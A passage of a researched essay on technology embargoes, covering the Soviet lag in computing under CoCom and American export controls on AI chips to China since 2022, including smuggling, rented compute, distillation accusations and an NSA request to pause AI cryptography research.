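Soviet planners also valued computers differently. They wanted them for scientific and engineering calculations. For this work they often preferred analog computers, which represent numbers as voltages or currents. In America, digital computers found a far larger market in payrolls, stock records and other office work. American firms that sold cash registers and punchcard machines had salesmen and repairmen who brought computers into ordinary businesses, and the Soviet Union had no comparable firms.

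The Soviet military could have demanded better computers, but for years it did not make them a priority. Engineers began designing its main large computer, the M-20, in the mid-1950s, and a transistor version appeared only in late 1964. Factories built perhaps 3,000 of the two models over about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. Goodman concludes that the military, which knew what the Americans were doing, must have deliberately decided not to close the gap.

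In the early 1960s, Soviet planners became interested in using computers to manage the economy. For this they needed a compatible family of computers, in which a program written for a small model also runs on the larger ones. Otherwise an enterprise would have to rewrite all its programs whenever it bought a bigger machine. The first Soviet attempt, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and poorly suited to office work, and the factory probably made no more than 1,000. IBM announced its own family, the System/360, in 1964 and started producing it in 1965. By 1970 it had built more than 35,000.

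### Copying the IBM 360

In December 1967 a Soviet official announced a new family of compatible computers, later known as Ryad, Russian for "series". The Soviet Union persuaded its East European allies to join the project and let them argue over the design. Some wanted an original one, partly out of national pride. The East Germans, who were already copying IBM, wanted Ryad to be compatible with the System/360. They prevailed because Ryad users could then run the vast amount of software that IBM customers had written.

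*Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a thesis on Western controls and Soviet policy, treats 1967 as a turning point. That year the Soviet government adopted a resolution that made importing foreign computers part of its plan to increase production. It moved money from its own computer research to foreign licences and hardware, and assigned some of its best engineers to copy Western machines. The shift came within months of an American decision to allow licences for low-performance computer production lines in Eastern Europe. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, later said that of the two possible paths, "we chose the wrong one".

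Copying took several years. About 70 to 80 research institutes and factories worked on Ryad, in countries with different languages and poor telephone links. The first small model went on display in 1971, but after a short production run it went back for redesign. At a Moscow exhibition in May 1973, the partners showed six of the seven planned models, three of which were in production. By then IBM was selling the successor to the machines they had copied.

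Ryad was nevertheless an improvement for Soviet users. Before it, many had relied on paper tape, or on card readers that crushed the cards and broke down constantly. Ryad gave them disk storage and printers that could handle Cyrillic, though most of this equipment was no better than what IBM had sold in the mid-1960s.

It is hard to know whether the Soviet Union would have done better by developing its own designs. Sulim's regret suggests it might have, and Cappiello argues that copying tied Soviet progress to the decisions of an adversary. But the Ural-10, a Soviet design, had failed. Before Ryad, users wrote most of their own programs, often in the numeric code of one machine, and could not easily share them. Only a widely used family of computers could solve that problem, and IBM's was the obvious one to copy.

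### The Soviet collection programme

The Soviet Union also collected Western technology on a huge scale. Most of what the West knew about this programme came from a KGB officer, code-named Farewell by the French, who passed internal papers to the West in 1981. The Office of the Secretary of Defense published much of the material in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985).

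Soviet weapons designers sent their requests to the Military-Industrial Commission, which had a fund of about half a billion rubles for meeting them. The State Committee for Science and Technology arranged legal purchases and scientific exchanges, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982). It passed requests it could not meet openly to the intelligence services. The KGB's Directorate T, created in 1963, specialised in this work. By the early 1980s it had about 1,000 officers around the world, some 60 of them based at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley, according to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025).

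A panel of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, examined the evidence in 1987. Its *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* reports from the Farewell papers that the Soviet programme to acquire Western technology fully met more than 3,500 requests between 1976 and 1980, about half of the total. Soviet officials calculated that the two ministries that gained most had alone saved $800 million in research. The panel warned that the officials had a motive to inflate their successes, since they were reporting to their superiors. It also found the Pentagon's own study of the programme's value to the Soviet Union unconvincing.

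About 70 percent of what the Soviet Union acquired was subject to Western export controls. The share was about the same in the late 1970s and early 1980s, although the West had tightened its controls in between. The tighter controls did not force Soviet agents to switch to uncontrolled goods, but they may still have had some effect, because the agents might have obtained even more without them.

Smugglers supplied many of the goods. Richard Mueller, a West German, set up front companies to buy controlled equipment and send it on. At one point he reportedly had more than 75 of them in Western Europe and the United States. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth many millions of dollars. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven large VAX computers, which engineers used to design chips. His companies had bought them in the United States through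 South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German officials seized most of the shipment, but some got through. Another network, run by Werner Bruchhausen, smuggled semiconductor equipment from 1977 to 1980.

Export controls could not prevent the most damaging losses, which came from the theft of military secrets. The National Academies' panel ranked espionage first among the ways the Soviet Union obtained useful technology, ahead of smuggling and legal purchases.

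### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known violation of the embargo took place in the early 1980s, when Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg Våpenfabrik sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could cut very smooth propellers. The deal was worth about $17 million. Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar machines.

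The sellers shipped the goods directly rather than through a third country. Norwegian officials registered the Norwegian part of the order as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese trade ministry recorded the machines as older models that CoCom did not control. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where the suppliers kept improving the software until 1984. Soviet submarines became quieter and harder for NATO to track.

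After the affair became a scandal in 1987, the United States imposed sanctions on the Norwegian supplier and an import ban on Toshiba. Galeev and Sastry say no other case of evasion drew a comparable response, and they think the reaction was so strong partly because Americans already feared Japanese competition in technology.

The extent of the harm from the sale is disputed. Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, traces an estimate of $30 billion in damage to an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet. Still, the case shows why a few machines can matter. The National Academies' panel thought losing a few units of most products did little harm, because making copies in quantity depends on a whole industry. It made an exception for "keystone equipment", meaning machines that make other machines or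 precision parts. The Soviet Union could benefit from the milling machines by using them, without having to copy them.

### How far behind the Soviet Union was

The dates in Goodman's history give the most straightforward measure of the gap.

| Technology | Western date | Soviet date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-program computer | 1949 (EDSAC, Britain) | 1951 (MESM) | 2 years |
| Large transistor computer | 1958 (Philco S-2000) | 1964 (M-220) | 6 years |
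| Computer with integrated circuits | 1965 (RCA Spectra 70/45) | 1972–73 | 7–8 years |
| IBM 360 and its Soviet copy | 1964–65 | 1972–73 | 7–9 years |

These figures depend on what counts as a Soviet equivalent. A small Soviet computer used integrated circuits by 1969, which would put the first copy only about four years behind. The table instead uses the date when Soviet engineers made the circuits work well in a medium-sized machine. Neither date reflects how many machines were built. The Soviet Union built just over 150 of its best scientific computer, the BESM-6, in 12 years.

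Government estimates for the following years conflict. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, put the American lead in electronics at about two to five years and attributed it partly to the controls. In 1985 the Pentagon calculated from the Farewell papers that the lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. If Mountain was right, the lead had hardly shrunk. In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry trailed the American one by eight to nine years.

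Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different things, such as the best chip Soviet laboratories could make and the chips Soviet factories could mass-produce. The Pentagon also wanted stricter controls, which gave it a reason to emphasise a shrinking lead. The National Academies' panel, which had access to secret intelligence, estimated that the Soviet Union was 5 to 10 years behind on average in most technologies with both military and civilian uses, and saw no sign that it was catching up. The gap in computers widened from the early 1950s to the early 1970s, but it is unclear whether it kept widening after that.

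Soviet leaders gave weapons programs the best engineers and equipment, and the panel found that Soviet forces had weapons as modern as the West's in many categories. A country can evidently lag far behind in computers and still be a dangerous military rival.

### What caused the gap

Goodman was wary of attributing the gap to the embargo. His later chapter *The Impact of U.S. Export Controls on the Soviet Computer Industry* discusses how hard it is to measure and compare technical achievements. It examines five technologies separately, including large scientific computers, disk storage and software, because the controls on each had a different history. The BESM-6's processor, for example, was about as fast as that of a major American machine of the early 1960s, but slow memory and unreliable storage and printing equipment kept the computer from working at that speed. Comparing only processors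 would therefore understate the gap, while an analyst who compared only printers might blame the embargo for a weakness caused by Soviet factories' neglect.

The embargo can explain little of the Soviet lag in computing before the late 1960s. By 1964 the Soviet Union was about six years behind the United States, at a time when its military did not much want better computers and its government was not buying all that it could. Britain, France and West Germany could buy nearly anything and still fell far behind the United States, though their businesses could use American computers while Soviet enterprises had to wait for Soviet copies. The embargo probably mattered more in the 1970s, when Soviet leaders wanted computers badly enough to pay smugglers for them.

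Central planning gave managers little reason to use new technology. A factory manager earned bonuses by meeting an annual output target, and installing new equipment could stop production long enough for the manager to miss it. If the equipment worked well, planners raised the next year's target. Scientists and engineers in different ministries often did not know what the others had already worked out, and some research journals took two years or more to publish a paper.

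Western computers kept improving while Soviet engineers worked on copying them. East European officials estimated that it took five to seven years from starting to copy a Western product to producing it in useful quantities. A copier can still catch up in a slow-moving industry, but computers improved so quickly that this delay alone kept the copier years behind. The panel thought that reliance on outdated Western equipment might even have widened the gap. Charles Babbage had made much the same argument about Britain's foreign competitors in 1832.

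The Soviet Union was also poor at using what it acquired. Xerox sold it 4,000 copiers, but a 1975 survey found that 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper, and many of the photocopiers stood unused. Soviet archives show a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Olympic committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Ministries sometimes asked several intelligence agencies for the same machine, and Soviet buyers often outbid one another.

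The Soviet chemical industry offers a rough test of what would have happened without the embargo, because Western firms sold it complete modern plants. Lind and Mastanduno cite the economist Philip Hanson, who found that the plants left the industry dependent on further imports. Some Soviet managers were so unwilling to rely on their own judgment that they made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve, telling the operator to use both hands and turn it three times anticlockwise. Computers might have followed the same course, leaving the Soviet computer industry with better machines but not necessarily the ability to build the next generation itself.

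Personal contact was also scarce. Galeev and Sastry point out that Soviet engineers had little access to the tacit knowledge of American ones. They name two exceptions, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, American engineers who worked in the Soviet Union and made rare breakthroughs possible. The Soviet government was partly to blame because it restricted its specialists' travel, but the West would not have welcomed them into its most advanced laboratories either.

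The widening gap therefore does not prove that the embargo worked. It does show that large-scale theft can fail to close a gap when the technology is changing quickly and the thief has trouble using what it steals. Nobody can know what the Soviet Union would have built with free access to Western machines, but the evidence suggests it would still have trailed, perhaps by somewhat less.

### Whether CoCom was worth having

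Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom "worked" despite its many failures. At the end of the Cold War, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argued that American superiority in military technology had done perhaps more than anything else to defeat the Soviet Union, and it wanted to keep CoCom. Hanson, more cautiously, called the embargo "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Merton considers the effort Moscow put into lobbying against the controls the strongest indirect evidence that they had an effect. This evidence is suggestive, but a government may lobby against a rule because it is expensive or insulting, whether or not the rule slows its weapons programmes.

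The sceptics included people inside the American government. Senator Henry Jackson called the export control system "a shambles" and complained that the Soviet Union had stolen whatever the West had not sold or given it. A CIA economist quoted by Merton said the agency was consistently pessimistic about the controls, because the United States often failed to get its allies to cooperate and Moscow usually found substitutes within its own bloc. In its 1986 estimate of the semiconductor gap, the agency called export controls only "possibly" a cause and put more of the blame on Soviet management.

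In 1962 the United States tried through NATO to stop its allies from selling the Soviet Union large steel pipes for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. West Germany obeyed and made its firms cancel signed contracts, but Britain ignored the order, and Italy and Japan also sold similar pipe. The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year, one of the few such delays that have been measured, and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe-making.

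American exporters complained that the allies interpreted the rules loosely and took sales from them. In 1978 President Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac, an American company, sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision the next year, but the contract went to a French firm. French officials complained that a CoCom member could block another's sales until its own companies had a comparable product to offer. Both sides had an interest in blaming their competitors, and the Office of Technology Assessment found mostly anecdotes to support either accusation.

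Disputes grew when Washington widened the controls. From 1976 the Pentagon wanted to restrict manufacturing know-how, because it believed a buyer could learn more from a production line than from its products. Several allied governments answered that they had no legal power to control know-how. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the Americans also pressed for tighter limits on personal computers, which were sold in ordinary shops.

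Most European and Japanese officials interviewed by the Office of Technology Assessment said that things would be different without CoCom, but not by much. They said their governments would still have banned weapons sales, and the Soviet Union exported too little to buy much more Western equipment. One computer executive said that Soviet bureaucracy alone would have kept his company from building computers in Sverdlovsk. Officials and businessmen who wanted more trade had an incentive to play down the embargo's effect, but the Soviet shortage of foreign currency was real.

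The National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology*, part of a 1991 study, warned that political upheaval in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had made intelligence less available and less reliable just when officials needed it to decide what to control. CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994. Two years later a larger group of countries, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which members share information about sensitive exports but each decides for itself what to sell.

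Mastanduno, who wrote a history of CoCom in 1992, reassessed the embargo with Lind in 2025. They think it plausibly helped to preserve the Western lead, but that the Soviet economy's inability to use foreign technology was perhaps the most important reason for the gap. They also conclude that controls tend to expand and become harder to enforce, and that they strain alliances even when the allies agree on the threat. The evidence on computers fits their view well. CoCom made Western technology slower and more expensive to get, at some cost to Western exporters, and the Soviets wasted much of what they obtained.

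## Chip controls, secrecy and the American lead in AI since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has run a new embargo on computing, this time against China, covering the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the machines that make those chips. Chinese AI models trail American ones by months, whereas Soviet computers trailed by seven or eight years in the early 1970s. The American government was still changing the rules in late 2026.

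### Why chips are the chokepoint

Developers train an AI model by running calculations on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The processing power this takes, called compute, has mattered more than almost anything else in AI for the past decade, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spent even more.

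A government can control chips more easily than the other things an AI developer needs. Researchers publish their methods and change jobs, much of the training data is on the open internet, and a finished model is a file that someone can copy. Chips are physical goods, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines from ASML, a Dutch company and the only seller of equipment that prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Three firms in South Korea and the United States supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

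The companies in the chip supply chain all use some American technology, and the US government claims legal authority over foreign goods made with it, so the government can bar a Taiwanese factory from making certain chips for a Chinese customer. It had a similar power over re-exported goods in the CoCom years.

Prospectors soon found more uranium after 1944, when it had looked like a comparable chokepoint, but advanced chips have to be manufactured. A rival denied them has to smuggle them, rent them, or build an industry that can make them.

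### From the first controls to the reversals

The rules of October 2022 banned the sale to China of chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with each other very quickly. They also restricted equipment for advanced chip factories and barred Americans from helping run such factories in China. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the equipment, added their own restrictions in 2023. The Dutch had never allowed ASML to sell China an EUV machine.

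Nvidia responded by designing chips for the Chinese market that stayed just within the limits. Its H800 calculated as fast as its best chip, the H100, but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this loophole by basing the limits mainly on processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much weaker but still good at running trained models. In December 2024 the department added controls on fast memory.

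In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and put export controls on some models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

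In April 2025 the administration required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but in July it promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, if the government received 25 percent. The Commerce Department agreed in January 2026 to consider such sales case by case.

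Supporters of these sales, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Opponents answered that the sales would give China the one thing it could not make in quantity. Anthropic was among the companies that wanted stricter controls. British machine makers and cotton manufacturers had split in much the same way in 1825.

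### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have supplied an unknown share of China's demand for advanced chips since the controls began. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A small fraction of 140,000 chips would be enough for a serious attempt at training a competitive model, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used only 2,048 H800 chips for the main training run of its V3 model. But developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

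Chip smugglers have disguised their goods, as smugglers of British spinning machines once did. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Workers in an American warehouse had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

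Renting chips abroad was simpler than smuggling them and, according to most lawyers, often legal. A Chinese company could train its models on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing them. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor on behalf of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology firms.

In mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

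The rule defines "significant" by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The limit for each data centre or group of linked ones is 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s, which is well under half the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3.

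According to Morrison Foerster, the rule is hard to avoid because it applies even if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive, or if someone has built the chips into a foreign product. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the department fears that buyers will pass them on, though American companies operating there are mostly exempt. The same rule formally abolished most of Biden's Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, so American AI export policy now relies more on resource denial than it would have under the Diffusion Rule.

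The clearest estimate of the rule's possible effect comes from Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the gap to stretch to 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At 12 months, its best model would be six months old on average, up from three. Slower releases alone would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, or more if each new model were also a smaller step forward.

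This is a forecast from anonymous sources, and it assumes that Moonshot finds no replacement for the rented chips. It may find some, because the limit still allows small clusters, and smugglers and Huawei can supply other chips. Early signs suggest the rule has had some effect. Asian data centres have been looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November.

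### Chips made in China

China's best AI chips come from Huawei, and the controls have limited their quality as well as their number. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, has no EUV machines. It prints fine circuits with older equipment by exposing the same layer several times, which costs more and ruins more chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia sells millions a year. The same month Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said that its chips were a generation behind American ones.

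Some of Huawei's supply came from a failure of enforcement. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (Allen, 2025) reported that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies, the pieces of silicon at the centre of a chip, for companies that hid that Huawei was the real customer. Huawei's most advanced chip at the time used two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips, several times what Kessler thought Huawei could make in a year.

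Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system, which went on sale in 2025, links 384 chips and delivers more total processing power than Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent, but uses about four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra consumption is manageable. Software was a harder problem. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had repeatedly failed to train a new model on Huawei chips and had returned to Nvidia chips for training, while still using Huawei's to run the model.

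Chinese manufacturers will probably stay behind until they have EUV machines. Reuters reported in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips* (2025) that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it, partly from components of older machines bought second-hand, and at least one recruit received an identity card in a false name. The prototype could generate the ultraviolet light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from a prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019.

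The Shenzhen engineers should need less time than ASML did, because they know that the method works and some of them have practical experience with it. Samuel Slater had the same advantages when he built water frames in Rhode Island. But chip factories need dozens of reliable machines, not just a prototype, and Western suppliers will have improved theirs by the time China has them.

### How many months behind

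Epoch AI measures the gap between American and Chinese models with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. By this measure, every model at the frontier between 2023 and December 2025 was American. Chinese models took an average of seven months to reach the same scores, with a range of four to 14 months.

The best figures for 2026 compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which only their makers hold. This is a fair substitute for a national comparison because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, though it leaves out China's closed models. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months from January to May, compared with three months in Epoch's study of October 2025.

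The scores of a few individual models show how uncertain such averages are.

| Model | Maker | Release | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |

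When Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, it scored below GPT-5, which was already more than five months old. Kimi K2.6 scored below Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old by then. Both were therefore further behind than the four-month average. Epoch AI also puts the average gap at eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The margins of error are wide enough that Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, overlaps with its range for GPT-5.5 Pro.

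Other methods disagree by more. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent. A small difference in scores can still take months to close, so this figure is weak evidence of how many months separate them. In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek, and the discussion thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* took its title from the result. One commenter thought DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests and that the model did worse on questions it had not seen. The commenter also raised a less charitable reading, that the American government had found American models best on tests that only it could run. Secret questions prevent that kind of tuning, but outsiders cannot check them.

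The debate swung the other way in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the tests, so the comparison probably favors K3. Still, Chow (2026) treated the narrowing as an established fact in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might slip to as much as nine months behind.

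The gap in 2026 was therefore probably between four and eight months, with no steady trend. It seems to have widened a little in the spring and narrowed in the summer, and the November controls could widen it again. These figures cover only released models. American companies test models for months before releasing them, so the gap between the best models inside American and Chinese laboratories may be larger.

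### From o1 to R1

The best-documented first copy in AI is of OpenAI's o1, which the company released in preview on 12 September 2024. Earlier chatbots answered at once, but OpenAI had trained o1 to work through a problem in a long chain of reasoning first, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. The company announced that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but did not publish the method. It hid the chains of reasoning from users and showed summaries instead, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

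DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI previewed o1. R1 roughly matched the full version of o1, solving 79.8 percent of the problems on a hard American mathematics contest to o1's 79.2 percent. DeepSeek published the weights and described the training. Its researchers had found that a model rewarded for solving problems with checkable answers developed long chains of reasoning without being shown examples.

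The length of the monopoly depends on which versions one compares. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI previewed its own. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December, 46 days before DeepSeek released R1. By any of these counts, OpenAI's monopoly lasted less than five months.

The secrecy failed to protect the most useful fact, that the approach worked. Once OpenAI had announced o1, rivals knew that reinforcement learning could produce a model that reasoned, and they could look for the details themselves. Moonshot published a similar method in the same week as DeepSeek. The Smyth Report of 1945 gave Soviet engineers the same kind of help, but they still had to build reactors, whereas DeepSeek already had its chips.

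Chinese labs took longer to match OpenAI's stronger reasoning model, o3, than to make their first copy of a reasoning model. OpenAI announced o3 a month before R1 appeared and released a smaller version, o3-mini, 11 days after R1. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek's V3.2 of December 2025 still scored slightly below o3. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly above it in January 2026, nine months after o3 went on sale and 13 months after OpenAI announced it. DeepSeek also lacked the servers to meet demand for R1, and in February 2025 it temporarily stopped accepting new payments from developers.

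It is hard to say how much the chip controls delayed R1. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so R1 is evidence about controls that still had a large gap. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company was short of advanced chips, not money. He had reason to blame the United States, but DeepSeek's shortage of servers after R1's release supports his claim.

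### Distillation as a way round secrecy

OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without ever seeing the stronger model's weights, code or training data. Developers often distil their own large models into small, cheap ones, and the technique is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers denied that they had deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained some text written by OpenAI's models.

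Distillation is difficult to prevent because AI companies sell their models' answers, which competitors can use to train their own models. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The closest earlier case in this history is the machine exporters whose customers took the machines apart, though those customers had to buy a machine first.

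On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had already defended the technique as standard practice in talks with the Americans in July. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

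If distillation explains most of China's progress, the American government can claim that its chip controls were sound and that theft undermined them. Chinese companies would rather credit their engineers. The best test is whether progress slows when Chinese companies can get fewer answers to train on, and there is a little evidence on that. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the cause, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. If safeguards can delay a flagship model, distillation must have been saving Z.AI a good deal of time.

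But Z.AI had other ways to make progress. The week of that report it released GLM-5.4, a model with a new design and 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The company says it performs as well as models three or four times larger. Distillation cannot explain how DeepSeek and Moonshot got reinforcement learning working within months of o1, since OpenAI had hidden the reasoning they would have needed to copy. It probably explains part of how Chinese companies match American models cheaply, and less of how they learn new methods. A company that only distils will remain behind, because it needs a stronger model to learn from.

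### The pause on cryptography research

In late 2026 the American government tried secrecy as well as denial for one narrow use of AI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency, that they were advancing much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

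The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research, and to limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had stopped almost completely in November, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

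The companies answered on 5 December in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that did not mention a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. They also said American laboratories were not the only ones doing research.

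Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, had argued against a slowdown the day before. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, but distinguishes this from slowing research. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would hold back defenders without stopping their adversaries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that quoted her want to continue their work, but neither fact weakens her argument.

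By the companies' own account, two laboratories found weaknesses separately within a few months, which supports her on rediscovery. But both laboratories had far more compute than any Chinese company, and turning the weaknesses into a working attack would take much more. A rival might therefore need many months to repeat the work, unless someone stole it. The government's public warning also revealed to every codebreaking agency that there is something to find, just as the bombing of Hiroshima revealed that an atomic bomb could work.

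Secrecy needs to achieve less here than it did with the atomic bomb, because it has to last only until companies and governments have replaced the vulnerable encryption. A year's delay would help a lot, though it cannot protect messages that an adversary has already intercepted and stored. The argument for a temporary secret also does not easily justify a permanent one. The NSA has considered requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a first look at any significant finding. These would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the export of encryption programs. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". However, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the government should decide who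 sees such work.

### China and the Soviet Union as targets

China is far better than the Soviet Union was at using the technology it obtains. DeepSeek took four months to copy o1, whereas the Soviet bloc took years to copy a Western computer. Unlike Soviet factories, Chinese AI companies compete for customers and engineers, and they benefit immediately from a faster chip or a better method. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index, China produced 30 notable models to America's 50, and 41 percent of top research papers.

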